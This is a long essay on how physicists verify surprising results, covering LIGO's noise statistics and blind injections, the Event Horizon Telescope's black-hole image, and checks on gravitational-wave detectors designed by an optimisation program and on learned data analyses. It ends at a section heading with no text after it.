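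The physicists had sorted possible signals into three classes, because noise resembles some kinds of signal more than others. This gave noise three chances to produce a striking event, so they divided 608,000 by three and reported a false-alarm rate below one in 203,000 years. They calculated the probability of at least one such false alarm during the search as

P = 1 − exp(−T(1 + n)/T_b),

where T is the length of the search, T_b is the equivalent length of the noise record, and n is the number of noise events stronger than the candidate. With n = 0, 16 days divided by 608,000 years gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by three gives 2 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to 5.1 standard deviations.

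This limit was determined by the amount of data, not the strength of the signal. A longer record allows more shifts, and each shift covers more days, so the length of the equivalent noise record grows with the square of the observing time. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) used about three times as much data and put the false-alarm rate below 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or fewer than one false alarm in about 1.7 million years.

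To avoid the kind of selection that Levine had simulated, LIGO's physicists chose their settings using data from before 12 September. They knew about GW150914 within minutes, so they froze the settings of their main analysis at once. They also avoided changing the detectors until they had enough data. Collecting it took about six weeks because storms, earthquakes and other disturbances interrupted the observations.

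The physicists applied the same rule to a less obvious case, the second-strongest candidate, recorded on 12 October. Noise would produce a candidate this strong about once every 2.3 years, so there was a 2 per cent chance of seeing one in 16 days. They declined to claim it as a detection, although it looked like a merger of two black holes. In 2018, after improving the analysis, they accepted it as a detection.

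### Noise that reaches both sites

Shifting the records in time cannot measure noise that affects both detectors together, because the shift separates the matching signals from a shared disturbance just as it separates those from a gravitational wave. Tyson had worried about this kind of noise when he looked for radio interference with Weber's bars.

*Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal* (2016) describes how the physicists looked for disturbances that could imitate a gravitational wave. They created magnetic fields, radio waves, sounds and vibrations near the detectors, and measured how strongly the detectors and the surrounding sensors responded. The sensors responded more strongly than the detectors, so any disturbance large enough to imitate GW150914 should have been obvious in the sensors' records. Abbott (2016), in *Observation of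 Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, reports that disturbances in the second when the signal arrived could have caused at most 6 per cent of its strength. Lightning constantly sets off magnetic vibrations around the whole Earth, but these are too weak to produce a strong signal. Cosmic-ray showers extend only about ten kilometres, so a single shower could not reach both detectors, which are about 3,000 kilometres apart.

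Both detectors occasionally record "blips", brief bursts of noise with frequencies similar to those of a black-hole merger, and nobody had found their cause. The blips appear in the two detectors independently, so the shifted records include accidental pairs of them. The physicists could therefore measure how often blips would cause a false alarm without knowing what produced them.

### The Big Dog

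Five years before GW150914, the physicists had tested themselves with a blind injection, using Virgo, a detector near Pisa similar to LIGO, and an earlier version of LIGO itself. A few members could secretly add one or more fake signals to the data, or none, and seal the answer in an envelope. On 16 September 2010 the scientists on duty noticed a strong chirp within about a minute. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it the Big Dog.

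*“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's own account, describes what followed. Astronomers turned telescopes towards the supposed source and found no afterglow. The analysts estimated that noise would produce such an event once in 7,000 years, and could think of no plausible fault that would affect both sites. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an internal committee reviewed it, and the collaboration's members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They opened the envelope on 14 March 2011, in front of 300 people in Arcadia, California, and another 100 on a video link, and learned that the signal was fake.

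The analysts had found the signal and recovered its shape, but they had misjudged its source. They thought it came from two black holes, while the injection represented a neutron star (the very dense remnant of a collapsed star) and a black hole. They also placed it in the wrong part of the sky. These mistakes arose because the people who made the injection had used an outdated model of the wave and reversed its sign in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they got the right answers. They had not noticed the reversed sign themselves, because a different position in the sky could account for it.

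According to slides from LIGO (2017), the exercise made the collaboration agree for the first time on what evidence it would need for a detection. Collins, who watched the discussions, argues that even these data were not decisive alone, because the analysis relied on procedures that nobody could prove correct and that people had to agree on. His 2013 book on the Big Dog gives an example. If the event was real, shifting the records could pair its signal in one detector with noise in the other and produce strong false coincidences, which the analysts called little dogs. Keeping the little dogs would then overestimate the noise, but removing them would mean assuming that the Big Dog was real, which was what the analysts were trying to determine.

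The physicists kept such pairs when judging GW150914, which could only make it look less significant. They removed them when judging the second candidate, because they had by then accepted GW150914 as real.

The analysts also knew that the Big Dog might be fake. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, participants recall swinging between exhilaration and exhaustion as they wondered whether it was a joke. Their unanimous vote is good evidence that they could complete an analysis, but weaker evidence of how they would behave when fame and a real discovery were at stake. Some may have voted more readily because an error would embarrass nobody.

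### Ruling out another fake

When GW150914 appeared, many members of the collaboration assumed it was another injected test signal. The collaboration had told them that no team was making blind injections in the new detectors, but someone might have made an unauthorised one, or a software fault might have injected a signal. In *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, Evans describes a check that did not depend on anyone's word.

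A control system constantly adjusts the mirrors to keep each detector working. It takes readings from the light sensors, passes them through a series of filters and sends commands to the mirrors, recording the signal at about 30 points along this path. Evans used the sensor readings to calculate what the later records should contain. A fake signal added along the path would appear in the records but not in his calculation. For GW150914, the records matched his calculation. When he repeated the procedure for a test injection that resembled GW150914, they clearly differed from it.

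A fake signal made with the calibration laser would pass this test, because the laser pushes the mirror directly and its effect enters the data through the light sensors, as a gravitational wave's does. But a separate monitor records the laser's output, and at the time of GW150914 it showed only the usual calibration tones. Someone could also have tried to alter the data afterwards, but to do so convincingly they would have needed detailed knowledge of the filters and would have had to change all the records consistently. Evans considered this much less likely than a gravitational wave.

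Collins thought the event was a false alarm when he first read about it in the scientists' emails on Monday evening. By Thursday morning he had decided it was real.

### Relativity in the templates

The search that gave 5.1 standard deviations compared the data with templates, the signal shapes that general relativity predicts for mergers of different masses and spins. The physicists then used the same signal to test relativity, so they had to check that searching with these templates had not guaranteed a result in the theory's favour.

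A template helps because a weak pattern adds up over many measurements faster than noise does. Suppose a signal of height 0.5 lasts for 400 measurements, each with noise of size 1. Nobody could pick it out of one measurement. But if an analyst multiplies each measurement by the expected sign of the signal and adds the results, the signal contributes 400 × 0.5 = 200, ten times the noise's contribution of about √400 = 20. With a template of the wrong shape, many of the signal's contributions would cancel.

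Since the physicists did not know the masses in advance, they used about 250,000 templates. Imperfect matches with the templates reduced the strength of more than 99 per cent of the simulated signals they tried by less than 3 per cent. The number later grew, and *GstLAL* (Cannon, Caudill and colleagues, 2020) gives nearly two million for a search that reports events within tens of seconds.

A loud burst of noise can also score well against a template, so the physicists divided each candidate into frequency bands and checked whether each band contributed the share that the template predicted. They measured the mismatch with a number, χ², which is close to 1 for a good fit. If χ² was greater than 1, they divided the score by [(1 + (χ²)³)/2]^(1/6). For a burst with a χ² of 5, a score of 10 would drop to about 5.

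Relativity therefore influenced which signals the physicists were likely to find. If some waves had a very different shape, this search might miss them, and the physicists would collect only signals that seemed to support Einstein. But the templates could not make GW150914 look rarer than it was, because the physicists applied the same templates to the shifted records and counted how often noise matched them.

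Another search used no templates from relativity. It looked for bursts of extra power with a consistent shape at both sites, and it was this search that first found GW150914, as *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) records. A later analysis of this kind gave the following results, compared here with the template search:

| Search | What it assumed about the signal | False-alarm rate | Significance |
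|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | The shape relativity predicts for a merger | Below 1 in 203,000 years | Above 5.1 standard deviations |
| Bursts of power | Frequency rises with time | Below 1 in 22,500 years | 4.6 standard deviations |
| Bursts of power | No requirement that the frequency rises | 1 in 8,400 years | 4.4 standard deviations |

The evidence weakens with fewer assumptions, but even the last figure is strong. *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016) notes that the signal was also visible to the eye after simple filtering. When the physicists reconstructed the wave from general-purpose ripples instead of templates, it overlapped the template reconstruction by 94 per cent.

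They could say something about the source with very little relativity. The wave peaked at 150 cycles a second, and two orbiting objects produce two wave cycles per orbit, so they were circling each other 75 times a second. The way the frequency rose implied a total mass of about 70 Suns. By Newton's laws, two such objects must be only about 350 kilometres apart, where ordinary stars would have collided long before. Black holes are the only known objects heavy and small enough. (The step from the rising frequency to the mass does use relativity, because it depends on how fast the waves carry energy away.)

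The physicists also ran tests that could have contradicted relativity. They estimated the final black hole's mass and spin from the early part of the signal, then again from the late part, and the two estimates agreed. They let the numbers that control the predicted signal's shape vary, and found no need to change them. They also subtracted the best-fitting template from the data and searched the remainder for anything common to both detectors. They found nothing beyond ordinary noise, and concluded that relativity's waveform could be wrong by no more than about 4 per cent.

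### The objection from Copenhagen

In 2017 James Creswell and colleagues at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen questioned this subtraction in *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*. Using data LIGO had released, they subtracted the template shown in the discovery paper and found that the remaining records from Hanford and Livingston were correlated, with the same delay of about 7 milliseconds as the signal. If the noise was correlated, the estimate of false alarms from the shifted records would be too low. The Copenhagen group concluded that LIGO had not yet clearly separated signal from noise.

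An imperfect subtraction would have the same effect. If the true wave is S and the analyst subtracts 0.9S, a tenth of the wave remains at both sites, still 7 milliseconds apart. A correlation at that delay could therefore come from shared noise or from leftover signal.

Ian Harry, a member of LIGO, replied on the physicist Sean Carroll's blog that some of the critics' other evidence came from how they had processed the data. They had used a mathematical method that treats a stretch of data as if its end joined its beginning. Unless the data are faded out gradually at each end, the false jump where the ends meet creates correlations. Harry also found no significant correlation after subtracting a better-fitting template. The template in the discovery paper's figure was an illustration, and LIGO's physicists had not used that figure to calculate the significance.

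In 2019 Alex Nielsen and colleagues repeated the Copenhagen calculation. They found the correlation when they subtracted the template from the figure, but no statistically significant correlation when they subtracted the template that best fitted the data. They judged significance by running the same calculation on simulated noise and on stretches of LIGO data with no known signal. The Copenhagen group replied that the best-fitting template was questionable, and that part of the correlation returned when they fitted it to the data differently.

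The replies explain the correlation better than shared noise does. An imperfect template would produce a correlation that has the same delay as the signal and shrinks with a better fit, whereas shared noise would match that delay only by chance. The objection was still worth making, because a published figure that does not show the actual analysis makes a result harder to check. LIGO could have avoided much of the dispute by labelling the figure more clearly.

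### Gamma rays from GW170817

Two years after the first detection, astronomers got evidence that did not depend on LIGO's noise or templates. On 17 August 2017 the detectors recorded a chirp from two merging neutron stars. NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger, and its automatic system announced the burst before anyone announced the gravitational wave. The European satellite INTEGRAL also recorded the burst.

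Fermi sees about 40 short bursts of this kind a year. The chance that one would fall within 1.7 seconds of any given moment is about 40 × 3.4 seconds divided by the 31.6 million seconds in a year, or 4 in a million. The two sources also lay in the same part of the sky, which reduced the probability of a coincidence to about 5 in 100 million. This helped because a loud burst of noise had overlapped the signal at Livingston, so LIGO's automatic search had at first picked it up only at Hanford.

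About eleven hours after the merger, astronomers found a new point of light in the galaxy NGC 4993, which they already knew from other methods was about 130 million light years away. LIGO and Virgo had estimated the same distance from the strength of the wave, though with an uncertainty of up to a third. Comparing the two distances tested how strongly the detectors respond to a real wave, which the calibration laser could not test. If the detectors had responded several times more or less strongly than relativity predicts, the distances would have disagreed.

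### The tests with GW250114

On 14 January 2025 LIGO recorded GW250114, a signal from another merger of two black holes. Their masses were about 34 and 32 times that of the Sun, similar to those of the pair that produced GW150914 in 2015, but LIGO's detectors had become far more sensitive. The signal-to-noise ratio was 80, compared with 24 for GW150914, so physicists could divide the signal into parts and still learn something from each.

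They used this to test Stephen Hawking's 1971 theorem, derived from general relativity, that the total surface area of black holes cannot decrease. The physicists estimated the areas of the original black holes from the waves before the merger, and the area of the new one from the waves after it. In some analyses they discarded up to five of the strongest cycles in between, so that the two estimates would not use the same data. The total area rose from about 240,000 square kilometres to about 400,000, and the collaborations were 99.999 per cent confident that it had increased. A similar test with GW150914 in 2021 had reached about 95 per cent confidence.

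The physicists needed relativity to convert the waves into areas, but using it this way did not guarantee that they would find an increase in area. For a black hole that does not spin, the area is proportional to the square of the mass. The original pair spun slowly, so their total area was proportional to about 33.6² + 32.2², or 2,170. The new black hole had a mass of about 63 Suns, and its spin reduced its area by about 13 per cent, so the comparable figure is 63² × 0.87, or about 3,450. With the same spin, its area would have been smaller than the pair's total if its mass had been less than about 50 Suns. The merger would then have had to radiate about 16 solar masses instead of about 3, and the physicists could have found that it did.

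Another test used the ringing of the new black hole. Relativity predicts that it rings like a bell, with tones whose pitches and rates of fading depend only on its mass and spin. Physicists can calculate the mass and spin from one tone, but to test the prediction they need a second tone that fits the same values. They found a second tone in GW250114, and its frequency agreed with relativity to within about 30 per cent. In a paper published in 2026, they also found that this one signal limited some departures from relativity two or three times more tightly than dozens of earlier signals combined.

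### The Event Horizon Telescope

Radio astronomers trying to make an image of a black hole could not inject a fake one into the sky, but they could keep their analysts from seeing one another's work. In April 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes from Hawaii to Spain, observed the centre of the galaxy M87. On 10 April 2019 the collaboration published the first image of a black hole's immediate surroundings, which showed an orange ring with a dark centre.

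Each pair of telescopes measures one pattern of stripes in the source, and the farther apart the telescopes are, the finer the stripes. If astronomers had every pattern, they could add them up to get the picture, just as Abbe's theory treats an image as a sum of gratings. But the network had only a few telescopes, so many different pictures fitted its measurements. To choose among them, the analysts had to assume what a plausible picture looks like, such as how smooth it is. Someone who expected a ring might choose settings that produced one.

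The collaboration therefore divided its imaging experts into four teams, which worked for seven weeks in 2018 without discussing their results. Two teams used a traditional method that builds a picture from points of light, and two used newer methods that search for a plausible picture that fits the data. When the teams compared their images in July, all four showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond) wide and brighter at the bottom. Like Kepler's friends with their chalk drawings, the teams could not copy one another, but they all used the same telescope data.

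The collaboration next tested its settings on synthetic data by inventing four sources (a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs) and calculating what the telescopes would have recorded from each. Its members tried nearly 50,000 combinations of settings in three imaging programs and kept about 1,900 that reproduced the invented sources well. With these settings, the programs reconstructed the disc correctly and still produced a ring from the M87 data. None of the four shapes came from a simulation of a black hole, so the analysts had not trained the programs to find what relativity predicts.

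In 2022 Makoto Miyoshi and colleagues in Japan reanalysed the public data and found a bright core with three features and a jet leading away from it, but no ring. They argued that the collaboration's ring was an artefact. The network had no pairs of telescopes at the spacing that best measures details 40 microarcseconds wide, and the collaboration had allowed its programs to put light only within a narrow field. Miyoshi's group said this combination could produce a ring even from simulated data for a single point of light. They also said the collaboration had tested whether its settings reproduced invented pictures, but not how those settings handled noise.

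The collaboration replied that Miyoshi's group had misunderstood its data and methods, and pointed to four other outside analyses that had recovered the ring. Its tests with the disc and the blobs are also evidence against Miyoshi's explanation, because the same network gaps and settings did not produce rings from those sources. The tests don't completely rule out that explanation, since an artefact can depend on the particular source and its noise.

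New observations were a better check than another analysis of the old ones. In 2018 the network observed M87 again with an additional telescope in Greenland, which measured some of the missing patterns. In January 2024 the collaboration published the result, a ring of the same size whose brightest part had moved about 30 degrees. Gas around a black hole could easily move in a year, but a ring caused by gaps in the network would probably have changed when the Greenland telescope filled some of them.

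## Checking an instrument designed by an AI system

Three physicists, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, had a computer program called Urania arrange mirrors, lasers and other parts into new gravitational-wave detectors. LIGO's designers could say why each mirror was there, but these physicists tried to work out why the best arrangements should work only after the program had found them. They posted a preprint in December 2023 and published the work in *Physical Review X* in April 2025. The detectors would be kilometres long and exist only in simulations, so nobody can test one with a known signal, and checking a design mostly means checking the simulator.

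Krenn first tried this kind of search as a student in Vienna, when his group could not work out how to arrange its equipment to demonstrate certain quantum effects. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* recounts that he described the parts mathematically and spent a few hours writing a program to try combinations. By the next day the program had found an arrangement that worked on paper. A program like this changes a design, calculates whether the change helped, and repeats. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't learn from examples of human work.

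### How Urania searches

Even a few parts can be arranged in many ways. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, count 59,759 ways to arrange five mirrors and beamsplitters (plates that split a beam of light) in front of one laser. With eight parts there are more than a billion. A program cannot try them all. It also cannot move gradually from one arrangement to another, because a mirror is either there or not.

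The physicists avoided this problem by starting with more parts than they needed. They filled a square grid with cells, each containing a beamsplitter or a one-way device for light, with four mirrors around it. Lasers shine in from three sides, and sensors measure the light at the fourth. Each mirror's transmission is an adjustable number, so the program can remove a mirror by setting it to let all the light through. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463. With the right settings, the grid becomes LIGO Voyager, which would use cooled silicon mirrors and has been proposed as a successor to the present detectors.

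To score each setting, Urania runs Finesse, a simulator that gravitational-wave physicists use to calculate how their detectors behave. Finesse stretches the horizontal paths while it shortens the vertical ones, as a gravitational wave should, and calculates how much the output changes. It also calculates the noise in the output. Dividing the noise by the response gives S(f), roughly the weakest strain that the detector could register at frequency f. The program then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

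(1/N) Σ log S(fᵢ) + penalties.

The sum runs over N = 100 frequencies in the range that the physicists care about. Because of the logarithm, halving the noise at one frequency improves the score as much as halving it at any other. The penalties are almost zero until the light on some part exceeds what that part can withstand, and then they jump. The sensors, for example, can withstand only about 10 milliwatts.

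Urania began with thousands of grids, many with random settings. It worked on 1,000 at a time, adjusting their settings in whatever direction improved the score, and returned most often to the grids that were already scoring well. The scores improved in jumps, separated by long periods of little progress. The whole search took about 1.5 million CPU-hours, or 171 years on a single processor.

The physicists compared the new layouts with a version of Voyager tuned for each purpose by adjusting more than 50 variables. Comparing them with the original Voyager would have made them look much better than they were. At low frequencies, the best design was up to 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager, but at most 2.2 times as sensitive as the tuned one.

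The researchers put 50 designs that beat the tuned Voyager into a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, although the preprint's breakdown by purpose adds up to 59. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a summary of the published paper by Adhikari's group, gives the gains as volumes of space. A detector k times as sensitive can register the same event k times as far away, and so in k³ times the volume. One set of designs is for the vibrations that follow a merger of two neutron stars, at 800 to 3,000 cycles a second. The best of these would cover about 50 times the volume of the tuned Voyager, so it is about 3.7 times as sensitive. The general-purpose designs would cover two to five times the volume, which requires only 1.3 to 1.7 times the sensitivity.

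### What the simulator left out

When the physicists scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania found detectors with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. Suppose the score used ten frequencies between 20 and 5,000 cycles a second, and a design had a resonance 0.1 cycles a second wide at each. It could score a thousand times better than another design while being no better over 99.98 per cent of the range. The wave from two merging black holes would sweep through each resonance very quickly, so the detector would gain very little from them.

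Using 100 frequencies made such designs harder to find, but not impossible. A more direct check is to run the simulator at frequencies that the search never used. If the noise is low only at the scored frequencies, the improvement is an artefact of the scoring. The designs are public, so anyone who can use Finesse can run this check.

The search also exploited an omission in its main score, which covered quantum noise and fluctuations in the laser but not the thermal jiggling of the mirrors' coatings. The program could use cavities, which are pairs of mirrors with light bouncing between them, as short as 10 centimetres. The physicists later calculated the thermal noise of their simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with short cavities.

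A short cavity holds a narrow beam, which has more thermal noise because it averages over less of the coating's jiggling. For cavities of the same shape, the width of the beam grows with the square root of the length. The physicists raised the minimum length by a factor of 50, to 5 metres, which allows a beam about seven times as wide. After re-optimising the designs, they found that they could reduce the thermal noise and still have less quantum noise than Voyager. However, the general-purpose design will need better coatings to achieve its full advantage at low frequencies. The short cavities would also have to operate close to the point where they stop trapping light, although another group has run one even closer.

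In both cases, the search settled on a design that benefited from something the simulator had left out. A person designing a detector by hand can also forget thermal noise, but has no particular tendency to pick the design that benefits most from the omission. A search program does, because it selects designs by their simulated performance, and a design scores higher when the simulator omits one of its drawbacks.

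Random errors in a simulator also make a search overrate the design it selects. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The design that looks best will on average appear 32 per cent better than it is. Levine got a false signal from random numbers in the same way, by keeping the best of nine combinations of thresholds. Errors of this size could not make a detector look 3.7 times as sensitive as Voyager, but leaving a source of noise out of the simulator could.

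Krenn and colleagues list other effects that later searches should include. Their simulated beams keep an ideal shape and do not heat and distort the mirrors, and the physicists had not examined in detail whether a control system could hold all the parts in place. Anyone checking a design should take such a list from the paper or the program, because summaries can be wrong. For example, according to Caltech's page, the score includes coating noise and leaves out laser noise, whereas according to the preprint, it includes laser noise and leaves out coating noise, except for some extra designs that the physicists scored with thermal noise included.

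Physicists can test Finesse itself on a known object by simulating LIGO, whose noise they have measured. But LIGO's main mirrors weigh 40 kilograms, while two of the designs that the physicists explain in detail use some mirrors of only 10 grams. The same light would accelerate those mirrors 4,000 times as much. Finesse could therefore simulate LIGO correctly but still be wrong about these designs, just as Galileo's telescope passed its tests on ships but failed to show moons close to Jupiter.

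A design might also need parts more exact than anyone can make. To check this, the physicists changed one number at a time by 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, then readjusted the settings an operator could change on a finished detector, such as the laser power. In most cases this restored the sensitivity. They also changed all the numbers at once by random amounts of around 0.1 per cent or less. This made the designs worse, but the physicists did not consider the loss unreasonable. According to Caltech's page, some beamsplitters would need a reflectivity correct to about 0.1 per cent. These figures are useful to a manufacturer, but they come from the same simulator, so they don't account for anything it omits.

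Even a perfect simulator would not help if the score measured the wrong thing. SHiP, a proposed experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, needs a shield to deflect unwanted particles called muons. Calculating how a shield would affect the experiment's results takes a great deal of computing, so the shield's designers optimised a simpler formula that gives each muon a weight. Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, find that such substitutes often improve on the original design but fall short of what optimising the equipment and the data analysis together could achieve. Urania's score is also a substitute, since astronomers want to detect more events, and average noise over a range of frequencies only roughly predicts how many they will detect.

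### Working out why a design works

A finished grid has too many parts for a person to understand, so the physicists began by removing some. A program set each mirror in turn to its highest or lowest transmission and kept the change if the sensitivity barely fell. This usually eliminated most of the lasers. The physicists then simplified the design by hand, for example by replacing a cavity that only delayed the light with a single mirror. Then they looked for effects they already knew.

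Most of the designs the physicists examined had the same odd arrangement, with a separate laser feeding each arm instead of the single laser that LIGO's two arms share. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one of 152 watts. The two lasers run half a cycle out of step, so that at one output their light cancels while the signals from the two arms add up. To see whether this arrangement responds differently to a gravitational wave, the physicists replaced it with Voyager's in the simulation, and the response stayed the same. They also found that the two-laser arrangement resembled a scheme first proposed by Ronald Drever, who had earlier tested Weber's idea about stored energy.

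The general-purpose design does better at low frequencies because it cancels some of the noise caused by light pushing on its mirrors. Photons arrive irregularly, so their push varies and shakes the mirrors. The same irregularities appear in the brightness of the light, so a detector that reads the right combination of brightness and timing can cancel part of this noise. A 3-kilometre cavity near the output selects that combination at each frequency. Physicists had proposed this method years before. Urania's version also returns a little light from the cavity to the rest of the detector. In the simulation, this made the detector 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 cycles a second.

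In the design for detecting exploding stars, the signal passes through a 17-metre cavity between two 10-gram mirrors. The physicists gave all the mirrors infinite mass in the simulation so that light could not move them. The signal became about 1,000 times weaker, while the quantum noise fell only a little, so the gain came from the mirrors' movement. They recognised this as a new form of optical spring, in which light pressure pushes a mirror back towards its place.

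These tests resemble Hacking's advice to interfere with a specimen, except that the physicists interfered with a simulation. They learned why Finesse predicts the gain, but not whether a real detector would have it. The explanation makes a real test cheaper because it shows which part to build first. Physicists could set up the 17-metre cavity in a laboratory, push one of its mirrors by a known amount with a second laser, as LIGO does, and compare the movement and the output with Finesse's prediction. This would test the simulator under conditions that LIGO, with its heavy mirrors, cannot test, though it would not test the whole detector.

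The physicists found the design for neutron-star mergers the least intuitive of the three they describe in detail. To make it simple enough to follow, they accepted half the sensitivity of the original. In the preprint, the original is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager and covers about 69 times the volume. At half that sensitivity, the design would cover only about 9 times the volume (2.05³), so the version people can explain falls far short of the largest gain.

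Given these three explanations, Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* goes too far in claiming that nobody understands why the AI system's design works. But Hanks's news report for The Debrief describes many of the tricks in the wider collection as still baffling. Krenn expects this to become normal. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, he says that machines can now find superhuman solutions and that people have the task of understanding them.

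Early microscope makers had little theory to rely on, but they could test a microscope by looking through it and comparing it with another. A detector that exists only in a simulation cannot be tested this way. Until someone explains an unfamiliar design or builds part of it, the simulator's estimate of its performance is almost the only reason to trust it.

### Checking a fast simulator against a slow one

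Much of Urania's computing time went on running Finesse, which cannot directly calculate how a change in each setting would affect the score. Urania has to estimate this by changing settings slightly and running the simulation again, which takes longer as the grid grows. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate Finesse. A neural network is a program that learns to make predictions by adjusting many internal numbers to fit examples. This one predicts a detector's sensitivity and the light on each part, and it can quickly calculate how to change every setting at once.

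They first trained it on a million random designs, fewer than 5 per cent of which respected the limits on light. Next they used the network to search for better designs and ran about a million of the results through Finesse. They added these to the training data, trained the network again, and repeated the process for several rounds. The following table compares how long each method took to reach the same sensitivity:

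| Size of grid | Adjustable numbers | Time with Finesse alone | Time with the network | Finesse runs without and with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 29 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 54 minutes | 5.5 million and 2.2 million |
| 2 × 2 | 85 | 6 hours 5 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes | 9.6 million and 2.2 million |
| 3 × 3 | 169 | 32 hours 15 minutes | 3 hours 24 minutes | 25.6 million and 2.2 million |

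The comparison used small grids, so the figures show that the method is fast but do not show that it has found a better detector than LIGO.

Running the results through Finesse, the slow simulator, was essential. Changing one number in a grid can change the sensitivity by up to ten orders of magnitude, so a network that is right about most designs can be badly wrong about a few. A search that relied on the network alone would tend to find the designs it gets wrong, for the same reason that Urania found short cavities. Finesse exposes these mistakes, and each one becomes a training example for the network.

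But any effect missing from Finesse will also be missing from the network. If Finesse leaves out thermal noise, the two will agree about a detector that would be too noisy to use. A second simulator may not help much either. Krenn (2025) and a co-author presented a faster one at a conference, which their abstract describes as closely following Finesse. Comparing the two simulators could reveal programming errors in either, but not an effect that both leave out. The agreement between COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 had the same weakness, since their crystals came from one company.

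### Designs that people have built

In September 2026 *Nature* published a review of experiments designed by AI systems. According to Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments*, the review covers quantum optics, particle detectors, antennas for detecting neutrinos, and gravitational-wave detectors. In several of the studies, the programs' designs matched or beat those of specialists, though most of these comparisons, like Urania's, come from simulations. The article reports that people later built some of the designs in a laboratory, but it does not identify them or give their performance. Some of the designs were therefore practical enough to build, but someone deciding whether to trust the next one would also need to know how closely the finished apparatus matched the simulation.

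Small instruments should provide that evidence sooner than gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists at the Vienna University of Technology are beginning to use entanglement, a quantum connection between particles, in electron microscopes. Philipp Haslinger, who heads the university's electron microscopy centre, says in stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor* that human intuition is often weak here, and that AI systems can find microscopes a person would probably never have thought of. If someone builds one, its users can look at a lettered metal grid, as Hacking did, or compare its pictures with those from an ordinary electron microscope. They would still have to prepare the specimen in more than one way, since a new microscope would show artefacts of preparation, such as mesosomes, just as an old one does.

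### Unfamiliar designs and accepted physics

None of this work required anyone to accept a new law of nature. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial supera a científicos en el diseño de experimentos* (2026) reports Krenn's view that a few fundamental equations of physics already provide much of what is needed to design experiments. The examples that people have explained are new combinations of known effects, although Caltech's page credits Urania with entirely new ideas in physics. Krenn and colleagues name three conditions for using their method elsewhere: a very large number of possible designs, a clear way of scoring them, and a reliable simulator. People can write a reliable simulator only where they already know the relevant physics well.

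Finesse also assumes relativity's account of how a gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms. Someone who rejected that account would have no reason to believe any of Urania's scores. The evidence from the 2017 neutron-star merger makes this a small worry for now.

People who disagree about one of Urania's detectors accept the same equations, and only the arrangement of parts is strange, so they can settle the matter with a fuller calculation or a laboratory test of one part. If an AI system had also supplied the equations, a simulator based on them would give its detector a good score even if the equations were false.

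## Checking an analysis learned by an AI system

Scientists now use programs that learn their rules from examples to sharpen pictures, pick signals out of noise and estimate quantities from instrument readings. Unlike Finesse, these programs have no equations written in by physicists that someone who doubts a result can read. Their analyses still depend on theory, but much of it enters through the examples.

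The geologists in the earlier example time an echo to find the depth of a rock layer. In a written analysis, someone types in the speed of sound, v, and the program calculates the depth as vt/2, where t is the echo time. To make a learned analysis, a geologist could simulate thousands of echoes, each with a time t and a true depth d, and have a program find the number w that minimises the average of (d − wt)². If the simulator assumes that sound travels at 3 kilometres a second, every example satisfies d = 1.5t, and the program finds w = 1.5. In rock that carries sound at 4 kilometres a second, an echo after two seconds comes from a layer 4 kilometres down, but the program will calculate 3 kilometres.

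A geologist could easily notice that w is half the speed of sound. But a neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers, none of which is the speed of sound, and its users may not know what speed the simulator assumed.

### Theory in the training data

Philosophers disagree about how much theory a learned analysis contains. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) describe two camps in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. One holds that machine learning can do without theory, because a program processes data the same way whatever the data are about. The other holds that expert knowledge enters at every stage.

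Termine and colleagues think that both camps oversimplify, and that we have to distinguish building a model from using it. The procedure that fits a model to its examples can be largely independent of the science. Minimising the average of (d − wt)² would work as well for house prices as for rock. But a geologist who uses the result has to assume that the echo came from the layer and not, say, from a buried pipe. The paper introduces the terms "theory indifference", "theory-aid" and "theory-infection" for different degrees to which a field's theory can influence a model.

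Theory also entered the echo program when it was built, because the examples came from a simulator. Wilke (2026) points out in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* that simulated examples cover only the cases the simulator was set up to produce, which may not include the user's case.

Using real data doesn't remove the problem. Some weather programs learn from reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining measurements with a forecasting model. Wilke notes that these programs inherit the assumptions behind the reconstructions. He also reports that programs for classifying medical images have repeatedly relied on artefacts of the scanner instead of anatomy. For example, if most patients with a disease were scanned at one hospital, a program could score well by recognising that hospital's scanner.

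### Whether a good record is enough

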